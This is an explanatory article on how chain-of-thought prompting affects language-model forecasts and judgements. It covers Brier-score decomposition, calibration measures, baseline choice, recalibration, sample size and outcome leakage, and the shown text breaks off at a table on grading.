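# Chain-of-thought prompting for forecasts and other judgement tasks

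## What a step-by-step prompt asks for and how a probability judgement is scored

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought. An answer without them is a direct answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, so the steps can affect the answer.

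Step-by-step prompting comes from work on arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before each test question. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. It spells out that two cans make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary example would give only the answer. With these examples, the largest models more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. They gained very little or did worse on single-step problems.

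Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, one in which models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps and one in which they gave the reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as using no reasoning. So for word problems, the steps helped only when they had real content and came before the answer.

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea slightly further back, to the "scratchpads" of intermediate computation that Nye and colleagues used, mainly for programs. The worked examples soon proved optional. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports, the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought, and reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, need no such instruction.

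### One question, three requests

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. One question is whether the Cavendish variety will account for less than half of the world's banana exports in any year before 2035. The Cavendish took over the export trade after a fungus destroyed the previous leading variety, the Gros Michel. A related fungus is now spreading through Cavendish plantations, and none of the plants has resistance because they are all clones.

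To get a direct answer, Karger and colleagues gave the model the question and its background and told it to always return a probability between 0 and 1. If it could not answer, it was to give the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. The reply is a number, such as 0.15.

Their step-by-step prompt puts the same question in a single request but adds a procedure. The model restates the question, lists reasons for "no" and rates the strength of each, does the same for "yes", weighs the two lists and writes an initial probability. It then checks that figure for overconfidence or underconfidence before giving the final number. The reply might be a page long, cover fungus, resistant varieties and the slow pace of replanting, and end with a probability of 0.12.

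Question decomposition means splitting a question into sub-questions, answering each and combining the answers. Here one might ask how likely the fungus is to reach most of the big exporting regions by 2032, how likely growers are to lack a resistant Cavendish if it does, and how likely other varieties are to take half the trade if both happen. Answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 multiply to 0.09. The final forecast would be slightly higher to allow for causes other than the fungus, such as a change in taste.

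The last two formats overlap. Karger and colleagues also used prompts written by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The longest has fifteen steps. The model picks a base rate, adjusts it in percentage points and writes down a probability. It then makes a second estimate by writing two or three related statements and giving the odds of the original event if each were true. Finally, it chooses how much weight to give each estimate. Much of this is decomposition, but it all happens in one reply.

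Whichever format produced it, only the final number gets a score.

### What makes a task a judgement

A word problem can be solved by following a procedure. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, call a problem symbolic if a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system fits it. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is a commonsense question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. You could build a physical simulation of the river or write the question in predicate logic, but there is no agreed way to do either.

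A judgement task is one where no agreed formal procedure leads from the question to the answer. Examples include forecasting events, grading essays, diagnosing patients and choosing under uncertainty. These tasks may still involve calculation. In the banana question, the multiplication is easy, but deciding which past cases count is hard. A forecaster could use the fall of the Gros Michel, which is a single case of a dominant variety collapsing, or yearly changes in export shares, which would supply many cases and probably a much lower base rate. The choice between them can't be made by calculation.

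Many tasks require both formal reasoning and judgement. Sprague and colleagues cite a set of murder mysteries built on the rule that the murderer has motive, means and opportunity. The rule is formal, but deciding whether a quarrel over a will amounts to a motive takes judgement.

Written steps seem to help mainly in symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. Sprague and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that the average score in these tasks was 56.9 with a chain of thought and 45.5 without one. In all other categories, the average was 56.8 with one and 56.1 without.

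Most of these scores only count right and wrong answers, so the apparent near-zero effect on judgement can hide large changes in the probabilities. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes/no prediction. If writing steps moved every forecast from 0.55 to 0.95, accuracy would not change, but the difference would matter to anyone betting on the forecasts. Measuring the effect of steps on a probability therefore requires a score that uses the probability itself.

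### Two things called calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the simplest case, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. However, researchers use the word for two different quantities.

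A probability judgement can express how likely an event is, such as a 15% chance that the Cavendish banana loses its majority. It can also express confidence in an answer already given. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds "95%", the figure is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an early study of this second kind of judgement, in which models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true.

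Written reasoning can change what a model's confidence in its answer refers to, but not what an event probability refers to. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) observe in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, whereas confidence after reasoning estimates whether the answer it reached is correct. A model could therefore put 60% on a hard problem beforehand and 95% on its solution afterwards, and both figures could be well calibrated. In the banana question, the event is the same before and after a page of reasoning, so if the probability changes, either the model has taken account of something new or one of the two numbers is worse.

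Some studies collect both quantities. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Each reply gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, plus a separate overall confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers do not treat this confidence as the probability that the selected outcome is correct, so a reply could give a home win a 40% probability and report a confidence of 0.8 without contradiction.

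Open-ended forecasts also blur the distinction between the probability of an event and confidence in an answer. The answer to "Who will win the election?" is a name, and the number attached to it is confidence in that answer, even though the answer is about the future. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, therefore treat a forecast as an answer, a confidence and a record of whether the answer proved correct.

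A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes down. Researchers can also compute a probability from the tokens of the answer, since the model assigns a probability to every token it might produce. The two can differ, and users normally see only the stated figure.

### The Brier score

The standard score for event probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

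Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

f is the forecast, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the Cavendish keeps its majority, the three banana forecasts of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09 score 0.0225, 0.0144 and 0.0081, so the split question ranks first. If it loses the majority, the ranking reverses. A single question provides almost no evidence about which format is better.

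Over many questions the score behaves more usefully. Suppose events of some kind happen with frequency p and a forecaster gives each of them the probability f. A share p of the forecasts score (1 − f)² and the rest score f². The average is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which multiplies out to p − 2pf + f². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, rearrange this, in slightly different notation, as

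expected Brier = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The left-hand term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast f. The right-hand term is the penalty for missing the true frequency, and it is zero only when f = p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe, a property that statisticians call strict propriety.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a direct prompt gives a forecast of 60% while a step-by-step prompt gives 80%. The unavoidable part of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each forecast is off by ten percentage points, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, so both score 0.22. The step-by-step forecast is no more accurate, though it is more decisive and probably reads as better argued. It could still change what people do, because someone who acts only above 75% would act on the 80% forecast but not on the 60% one.

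If the true frequency is 60%, the two forecasts no longer tie. The unavoidable term becomes 0.24. The 60% forecast has no penalty and scores 0.24, while the 80% forecast has a penalty of 0.04 and scores 0.28. Making a forecast more decisive can improve its score, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the forecast starts relative to the true frequency.

### Splitting the score

Real question sets mix events with different frequencies, and there a forecaster can do something besides hitting the right level, namely tell likely events from unlikely ones. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, published a way to separate the two in 1973. Group the forecasts by their value. For each group k, with n forecasts of value f, let o be the share of events that happened, and let ō be the share over all the questions. Then

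Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) Σ n(f − o)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The sums run over the groups, and the split is exact when all forecasts in a group have the same value. Reliability measures calibration, but despite its name, a high value is bad, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate questions with different outcome frequencies, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes calibration as a lack of systematic mistakes and resolution as high information content.

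Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a probability of 80% and another 50 a probability of 30%, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second happen. Half of all the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. The 80% forecasts are ten points too high and the 30% forecasts are exactly right, which gives a reliability of 0.005. The observed frequencies in the two groups, 70% and 30%, are each twenty points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.04. The score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.215.

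Someone who answered 50% to everything would have perfect calibration and a score of 0.25. Bröcker (2008) makes the general point with a weather example in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain is reliable, but few people would call it informative.

Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or other context. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, on questions that closed on or after June 30, 2025, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. A constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.215. Recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities without changing their order, could have lowered the score by at most another 0.012. Resolution could have risen from 0.034 to at most 0.215, so most of the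 room for improvement lay in better separating the questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Nobody knows how much of that improvement any forecaster could achieve, since some events really are close to coin flips.

The same data show why Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. The model scored 0.207 on questions that closed before 2025, some of which it may have seen in training, and a better 0.193 on later questions. Its calibration improved, but the later questions were also easier to score well on because their outcomes were more lopsided. Its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, and its lead over a constant forecast shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. A fair test of written steps has to use the same questions for both formats.

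### Scoring confidence in an answer

For confidence in answers, the most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

A well-known weakness of ECE, noted by Finlay and colleagues, is that a model can appear well calibrated by writing its own average accuracy next to every answer, which doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. They therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better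 than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so recalibration that preserves the order doesn't change it.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them and gets 35 right. It assigns 50% confidence to the other 50 and gets 25 right. The table compares these figures with two replacements.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
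|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50%, as given | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 50%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The constant 60% scores better than the original forecasts on both ECE and the Brier score, even though it discards the only useful information the model provided. The overconfidence in the original forecasts worsens their Brier score by more than that information improves it. Recalibration corrects the overconfidence while keeping the information.

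A method can lower calibration error while making predictions worse overall. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that earlier researchers had ranked best by calibration error alone. Averaged over seven classifiers on one standard set of pictures, the method cut the miscalibration term from 0.063 to 0.009 but raised the Brier score from 0.781 to 1.832 (Resin multiplies these scores by 100). The share of misclassified pictures rose from about 5% to 11%. The method had merged predictions that were previously distinct. If a study reports only that ECE fell after step-by-step prompting, readers can't tell whether something similar happened.

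Mixing up the two senses of calibration can also distort a result, because an AUROC for confidence does not measure how well a model separates likely events from unlikely ones. If a forecaster gives 95% to 100 events, of which 95 happen, and 5% to another 100, of which 5 happen, the resolution is 0.2025 out of a possible 0.25. When the same forecasts are rewritten as "yes" or "no" answers with a confidence attached, every answer carries 95% confidence and 95% of them are correct. The confidence never varies, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.0475 either way.

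### What the steps could change

These measures help distinguish three effects that written steps might have on a judgement. The steps might add information, which would improve resolution, or correct the level of confidence, which would improve calibration. They might also change only the wording and decisiveness of the answer.

If a direct prompt assigns 80% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen, the score is 0.22. If step-by-step reasoning leads the model to assign 70% to every event instead, the score improves to 0.21, the best possible with a single probability for all of them. At 60% for every event, the score is 0.22 again. The score improves more if the reasoning helps the model separate likelier events from less likely ones. If it assigns 90% to fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 happen, the score falls to 0.17. This further improvement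 of 0.04 is four times the 0.01 gained by changing every forecast from 80% to 70%.

Bröcker's analysis explains why the gains differ in kind as well as in size. If one set of forecasts is a function of another, so that every 80% becomes 70% and every 30% becomes 35%, the new set cannot have higher resolution than the old. Steps that only lower or raise a number do what a fitted formula could do afterwards with almost no effort. To raise resolution, the steps have to bring in information about the individual question that the direct number did not already reflect.

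You can't tell from a total score which of these has happened. Bröcker notes that poor reliability in one set of forecasts can offset poor resolution in another. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained with different scoring rules made similar gains in Brier score, but some of the gains came more from correcting systematic bias and others more from information about the outcome.

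Small differences in Brier score take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over market prices, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. The numbers depend on how closely the two sets of forecasts track each other. Correcting the level in the example above improved the score by only 0.01, which a comparison on a few dozen questions would most likely miss.

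## How the direct answer used for comparison is obtained

The gain from a step-by-step prompt is the score with written reasoning minus the score of the direct answer. If the direct answer changes, so does the gain, even when the step-by-step replies stay the same. An evaluator can get a direct answer to the banana question in two ways. The easy way is to ask for only a number, which gives a requested baseline. The model may write a paragraph about the fungus anyway, and then the comparison is between two reasoned answers. The other way is to write the opening of the reply, such as "Probability:", and stop the model a few tokens later, which gives a forced baseline.

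Most published gains from chain-of-thought prompting are measured against answers from a model that was only asked to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. They then measured how much this matters.

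### The same models under two baselines

Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

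The researchers tested every model on every question in three conditions. In the first, they prompted the model to think step by step. In the second, they prompted it to give only the final answer. In the third, they started the response with an open answer box, and the model could add at most 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. Because small changes in wording can change accuracy, they ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the gains.

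The correct answer to one MATH-500 question is 3/2, the number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for the answer alone, one model wrote 84 tokens, including its working. When the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it gave the wrong boxed answer, "10 × 3/2". With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly.

Models asked for a direct answer wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on each mathematics benchmark and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models never did this and others always did. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but almost never in the short ones. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

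The long answers' accuracy was much closer to that of chains of thought than to that of direct answers. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, the requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought. Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", the models answered at length on a third of GSM8K questions.

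The effect was especially large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. This model was the most accurate in the study on both mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested answers (points) | Gain over forced answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
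| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The MATH-500 row covers 398 questions and the others 100 each. "Long" means over 16 tokens, or over 64 on HotpotQA. On MATH-500, the model wrote out steps in both conditions, so a reader who saw only the requested baseline would wrongly conclude that a strong model hardly needs them. If long requested answers score like chains of thought and short ones like forced answers, chain-of-thought prompting can improve only the 21% of answers that are short. The expected gain is then 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

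Because models differ in how often they reason unasked, the baseline also changes which of them seem to benefit most. For each pair of the 29 models, Ariel and colleagues checked which gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Many of these reversals involved small differences, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines. Among six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, the order reversed in 9 of 45 comparisons across the first three benchmarks.

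### How far the mathematics carries over

None of these benchmarks requires a probability as an answer. BIG-Bench Hard is closer to judgement than arithmetic is, but its questions still have one correct answer, and a chain of thought raised scores on its symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than on its language tasks.

HotpotQA is more informative about tasks where reasoning steps hardly help. Chain of thought scored on average 0.9 points higher than requested answers but 1.3 points lower than forced ones, so the choice of baseline decided whether it looked slightly useful or slightly harmful. The cause is unclear. Answer length was a poor sign of reasoning on this benchmark, and the correction for long answers did not help. The choice of baseline may well matter as much for judgement tasks. Sprague and colleagues' averages for non-symbolic tasks with and without chain of thought differed by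 only 0.7 points, and a two-point shift in the baseline would be larger than that difference.

The form of the answer also affects how often a model reasons when asked for a direct answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, turned the reasoning mode of six models off, or down to its minimum, and still found visible reasoning steps in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and almost all replies to open-ended ones. The open-ended questions were all mathematics, so the subject may explain some of the difference. However, when they gave one model the same numerical questions in different forms, it reasoned less often when checking a proposed answer (37%) than when producing its own (90%).

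For some models, how often they wrote out a reasoning step depended heavily on the question's subject. On four-option questions, Qwen3-32B did so for 60% of science and mathematics questions and 4% of humanities questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for over 80% of each group.

A forecast doesn't fit neatly into either of these cases, because the event is yes/no but the model can reply with any number. When asked for a direct forecast, one model may give almost no reasoning and another may give a lot. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a control prompt that asks for a percentage in a set format, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room to reason. Counting the long replies would take almost no effort and would show whether models are reasoning in the baseline.

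### What forcing may distort

Forcing an answer removes the written reasoning, but it can also change other things. Lei and colleagues began each model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box, then scored the first thing the model put in the box. Compared with just switching the reasoning mode off, this lowered the average accuracy of four models by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open-ended questions.

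The 51-point loss makes sense because these models normally write out their working on such questions. The 9-point loss is harder to explain this way. Few yes/no replies contained any reasoning, and plainly telling the models to give no reasoning removed nearly all of it without hurting accuracy. Most of the 9-point loss therefore probably comes from the forced format. Some models left the first box empty or unclosed, and others answered in the box and then revised the answer.

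Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply can also raise accuracy. In Ariel and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 36.2% of MATH-500 questions right when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Reasoning in the requested answers can't explain the gap, because only 4% of those answers were long and reasoning should have made them more accurate.

The choice of scoring rule adds another difficulty. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ministral 3 8B's forced answers were right 17.8% of the time under strict rules and 48.5% of the time when correct answers in the wrong format also counted. The lenient rule reduced the apparent benefit of a chain of thought from 59.6 points to 33.8. A forced probability, however, is easy to read, and forcing works on forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model's forced answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of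 test questions.

Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, so a careful study would report both. If they give different results, anyone deciding whether to use written steps should look at the baseline that matches how they would otherwise use the model, which will usually be the requested direct answer.

### Models that always reason

With the strongest current models, a direct answer may not be available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in both models, and requests that try to disable it or supply the opening of the reply return an error. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, a line asking Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking. A tight token limit doesn't help either, because thinking counts towards the limit and can use it up before any answer appears.

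OpenAI also rejects requests to set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol to "none", and its interface does not show the reasoning tokens. Google Cloud offers no way to turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some models can do hidden reasoning before they reply, whether the prompt asks for a direct answer or a step-by-step one. Comparing the two prompts on such a model measures the effect of asking for additional, visible reasoning in the reply. If the two prompts do equally well, the additional reasoning didn't help, but this is little evidence about whether reasoning helps in general.

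One alternative is to compare low effort with high effort, which measures the value of additional reasoning. Another is to use a less capable model that still accepts an effort setting of "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna among these. But the gains measured on a less capable model may not carry over to stronger ones. In Ariel and colleagues' panel, models with more accurate forced answers tended to improve more on those answers when they used a chain of thought.

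### Giving both formats the same computation

A chain of thought also uses more output tokens than a direct answer. With the tokens for one 500-token chain of thought, an evaluator could instead collect 50 direct answers of ten tokens each and average them. Wei and colleagues controlled for the extra tokens with a row of dots, but averaging is a more serious alternative to chain-of-thought prompting because nobody would choose to use dots in practice.

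If a model's direct forecasts for a question have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that scatter adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a single forecast. Averaging k independent forecasts divides that term by k, so averaging ten reduces it to 0.001 and improves the expected score by 0.009 without any step-by-step reasoning. A step-by-step prompt that beats one direct answer by 0.01 would therefore beat the average of ten by only 0.001.

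Averaging does not remove errors that all the forecasts share. If a model always puts the Cavendish's chances 20 points too low, the average will also be 20 points too low. So if forecasts made with written steps are more accurate than the average of many direct answers, the steps have probably done more than smooth out random variation. The direct answers need to vary, which requires sampling with some randomness or rewording the question. The model also processes the question again for each new request, so a strict comparison should count input as well as output.

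An average may still need its confidence adjusted. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested statistical corrections to the mean of several forecasts, and the best one moved the mean towards 0 or 1. If the step-by-step forecasts are closer to 0 or 1 than the averaged direct ones, they could get a better Brier score for that reason alone.

### Recalibrating both formats

A second control removes this advantage by recalibrating both sets of forecasts. The usual formula is

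logit f′ = a + b logit f

where f is the original forecast, f′ is the adjusted one, and logit f is the natural logarithm of the odds, f/(1 − f). The constant a moves all forecasts up or down. The slope b moves them away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. With a = 0 and b = 2, for example, the odds are squared: a forecast of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, becomes odds of 9 to 4, or 69%.

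Suppose that a direct prompt gives 60% to 100 events and 40% to another 100, while a step-by-step prompt gives 80% and 20% to the same groups. If 80 events in the first group happen and 20 in the second, the direct forecasts score 0.20 and the step-by-step forecasts 0.16. Recalibrating the direct forecasts with a = 0 and b = 3.42 also turns them into 80% and 20%, and the two formats tie, so the steps changed only the level of confidence. If the step-by-step forecasts had still scored better after both sets were recalibrated, the steps would probably have improved resolution.

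Researchers have to estimate a and b separately for each format, on questions they do not use for the final comparison. Values taken from earlier work can make forecasts less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed slope of √3 from earlier work worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits both numbers while leaving out one forecast at a time, but forecasts made on other dates for the same question can remain in the fitting data. The paper acknowledges that this may make the results too optimistic. It also reports that a model was overconfident on questions from one source and underconfident on questions from another, which a single pair of values for a and b cannot fix.

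A model's score can depend heavily on how confident its answers are. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of results from biology experiments and asked how probable a hypothesis was. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, yet its Brier score was not significantly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Recalibration brought the calibration of models not trained for the task close to that of models that were.

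The same researchers compared an open model, Qwen3, with and without reasoning before its answer. At first, the model did better with reasoning. After they trained both versions to minimise the Brier score, the version that answered immediately did marginally better. Training also improved how well the models ranked hypotheses, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of recalibration. It does suggest that, on this task, the model could learn to answer directly without losing the benefit of reasoning.

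### How many questions a comparison needs

All of these comparisons may come down to differences of about 0.01 in Brier score. The number of independent questions needed to detect a difference is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the true difference and s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the two formats. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

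If s is 0.128, the value Schoenegger and colleagues report for a step-by-step prompt against their control, then detecting a difference of 0.01 requires n = (2.8 × 0.128 / 0.01)², or about 1,285 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires about 320, and 0.005 requires more than 5,000. With 100 questions, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 0.036, several times the effect one might expect from a change of prompt.

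These figures assume that both formats are tested on the same questions. If they were tested on different questions, and individual Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.16, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 4,000 questions per format.

The 391 pairs of forecasts behind the 0.128 may not be independent, because they cover only 100 questions, each put to four models. If the models' differences on a given question had a correlation of 0.5, the 391 pairs would carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. Different questions can also overlap, so twenty questions about the same election are closer to one independent question than to twenty.

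### When the model already knows the outcome

Few evaluators want to write more than a thousand new questions and wait months for the outcomes. Past questions are far more convenient, but the model may have read the answers during training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes forecasts of future events as the ideal test, and identifies less obvious leaks in tests on past events. For instance, journalists write less about a company after it shuts down. A question set built from later news will then contain few questions about how that company is doing, so the presence of such a question hints that the company survived.

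Search tools also leak information published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses about 390 resolved questions to test the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo, which should exclude such information. It got through often enough to inflate the forecasting scores substantially.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent leaked knowledge from affecting its forecast. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) distinguishes between leaving later facts out of the reasoning and forecasting without them. A model can leave them out of its reasoning while the leaked knowledge still improves its Brier score, so checking the chain of thought for mentions of the outcome is not enough to rule out a leak.

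Published training cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model's training data covers. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) traces the US Federal Reserve policy documents in the training data of one open model, OLMo-2, and finds that they stop in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. That error is harmless for a forecasting test, but if training data ran past the stated cutoff, it could include the outcomes the model is asked to forecast.

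Comparing the two formats on the same questions can still mislead if the model's training data included the outcomes. A chain of thought may let the model recall an outcome, write it down and reason from it, while a forced answer gives it only one chance. Better recall would then look like better judgement. If the direct answer also reflects the known outcome, both formats will score well and the comparison will not show a real difference in forecasting ability. The surest protection is to collect both forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

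## What written steps do to grading, diagnosis and other decisions

The best-known evidence on written steps and judgement, now about two years old, comes from Sprague and colleagues, who took comparisons from papers at three 2024 conferences and sorted them by type of task. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics, 6.9 in logic and less than one in everything else.

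The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same divide. They asked for direct answers without enforcing them, but checked that the answer came early in the reply. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a maths test, but by almost nothing on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

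### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues explain the divide by splitting problems into planning and execution. Planning turns the question into a formal statement, and execution solves it. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people, overstating the number by 20%. The plan is the equation 1.2 × n = 48, where n is the true number, and the execution is 48 / 1.2 = 40.

The researchers had models write plans as Python programs or logical formulas. They compared three ways of executing a plan: having the model answer at once, having it work through the plan in writing, and having a separate program solve it. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, not from having the plan itself. In most settings, the separate program did better still.

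Judgement tasks usually involve little calculation. The only calculation in the banana question is a short multiplication. If written steps mainly help a model keep track of a long calculation, they should add little to judgement tasks. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered only mathematics and logic, but it is consistent with the small gains on other kinds of task.

A more recent paper, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), supports the divide. Kurtulush preregistered predictions and tested three open models with up to 32 billion parameters, capping direct answers at 32 tokens on most benchmarks. Written steps added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and a set of school science questions. Direct answers became less accurate as problems required more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought hardly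 changed. One explanation is that a model can do only limited sequential processing before each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there.

Kurtulush had also predicted that written steps might harm the non-mathematical answers. They didn't, and some apparent losses disappeared once the scoring program extracted answers from long replies correctly. Any study that reports harm from a chain of thought needs to rule out this kind of error.

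A near-zero average can still hide large effects in both directions, and studies of particular kinds of judgement have found both.

### Grading

Developers often use language models to grade other models' writing. Among the studies that Sprague and colleagues reviewed, one on grading dialogues found a large gain from written steps, while others on scoring essays found none. Whether the steps help depends partly on how the evaluator reads the grade.

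A model that grades answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the average scores are 7.4 and 6.6, which show a preference for the first answer. If a chain of thought pushes nearly all the probability onto 7 in both cases, the averages become nearly equal and most of that preference disappears.

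Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four models grade pairs of answers, with and without writing a brief explanation first. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on the RewardBench benchmark, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is a fall from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 on the nine-point scale.

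The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice on RewardBench, counting a tie as half an agreement. Each cell gives the percentage with written steps, then without.

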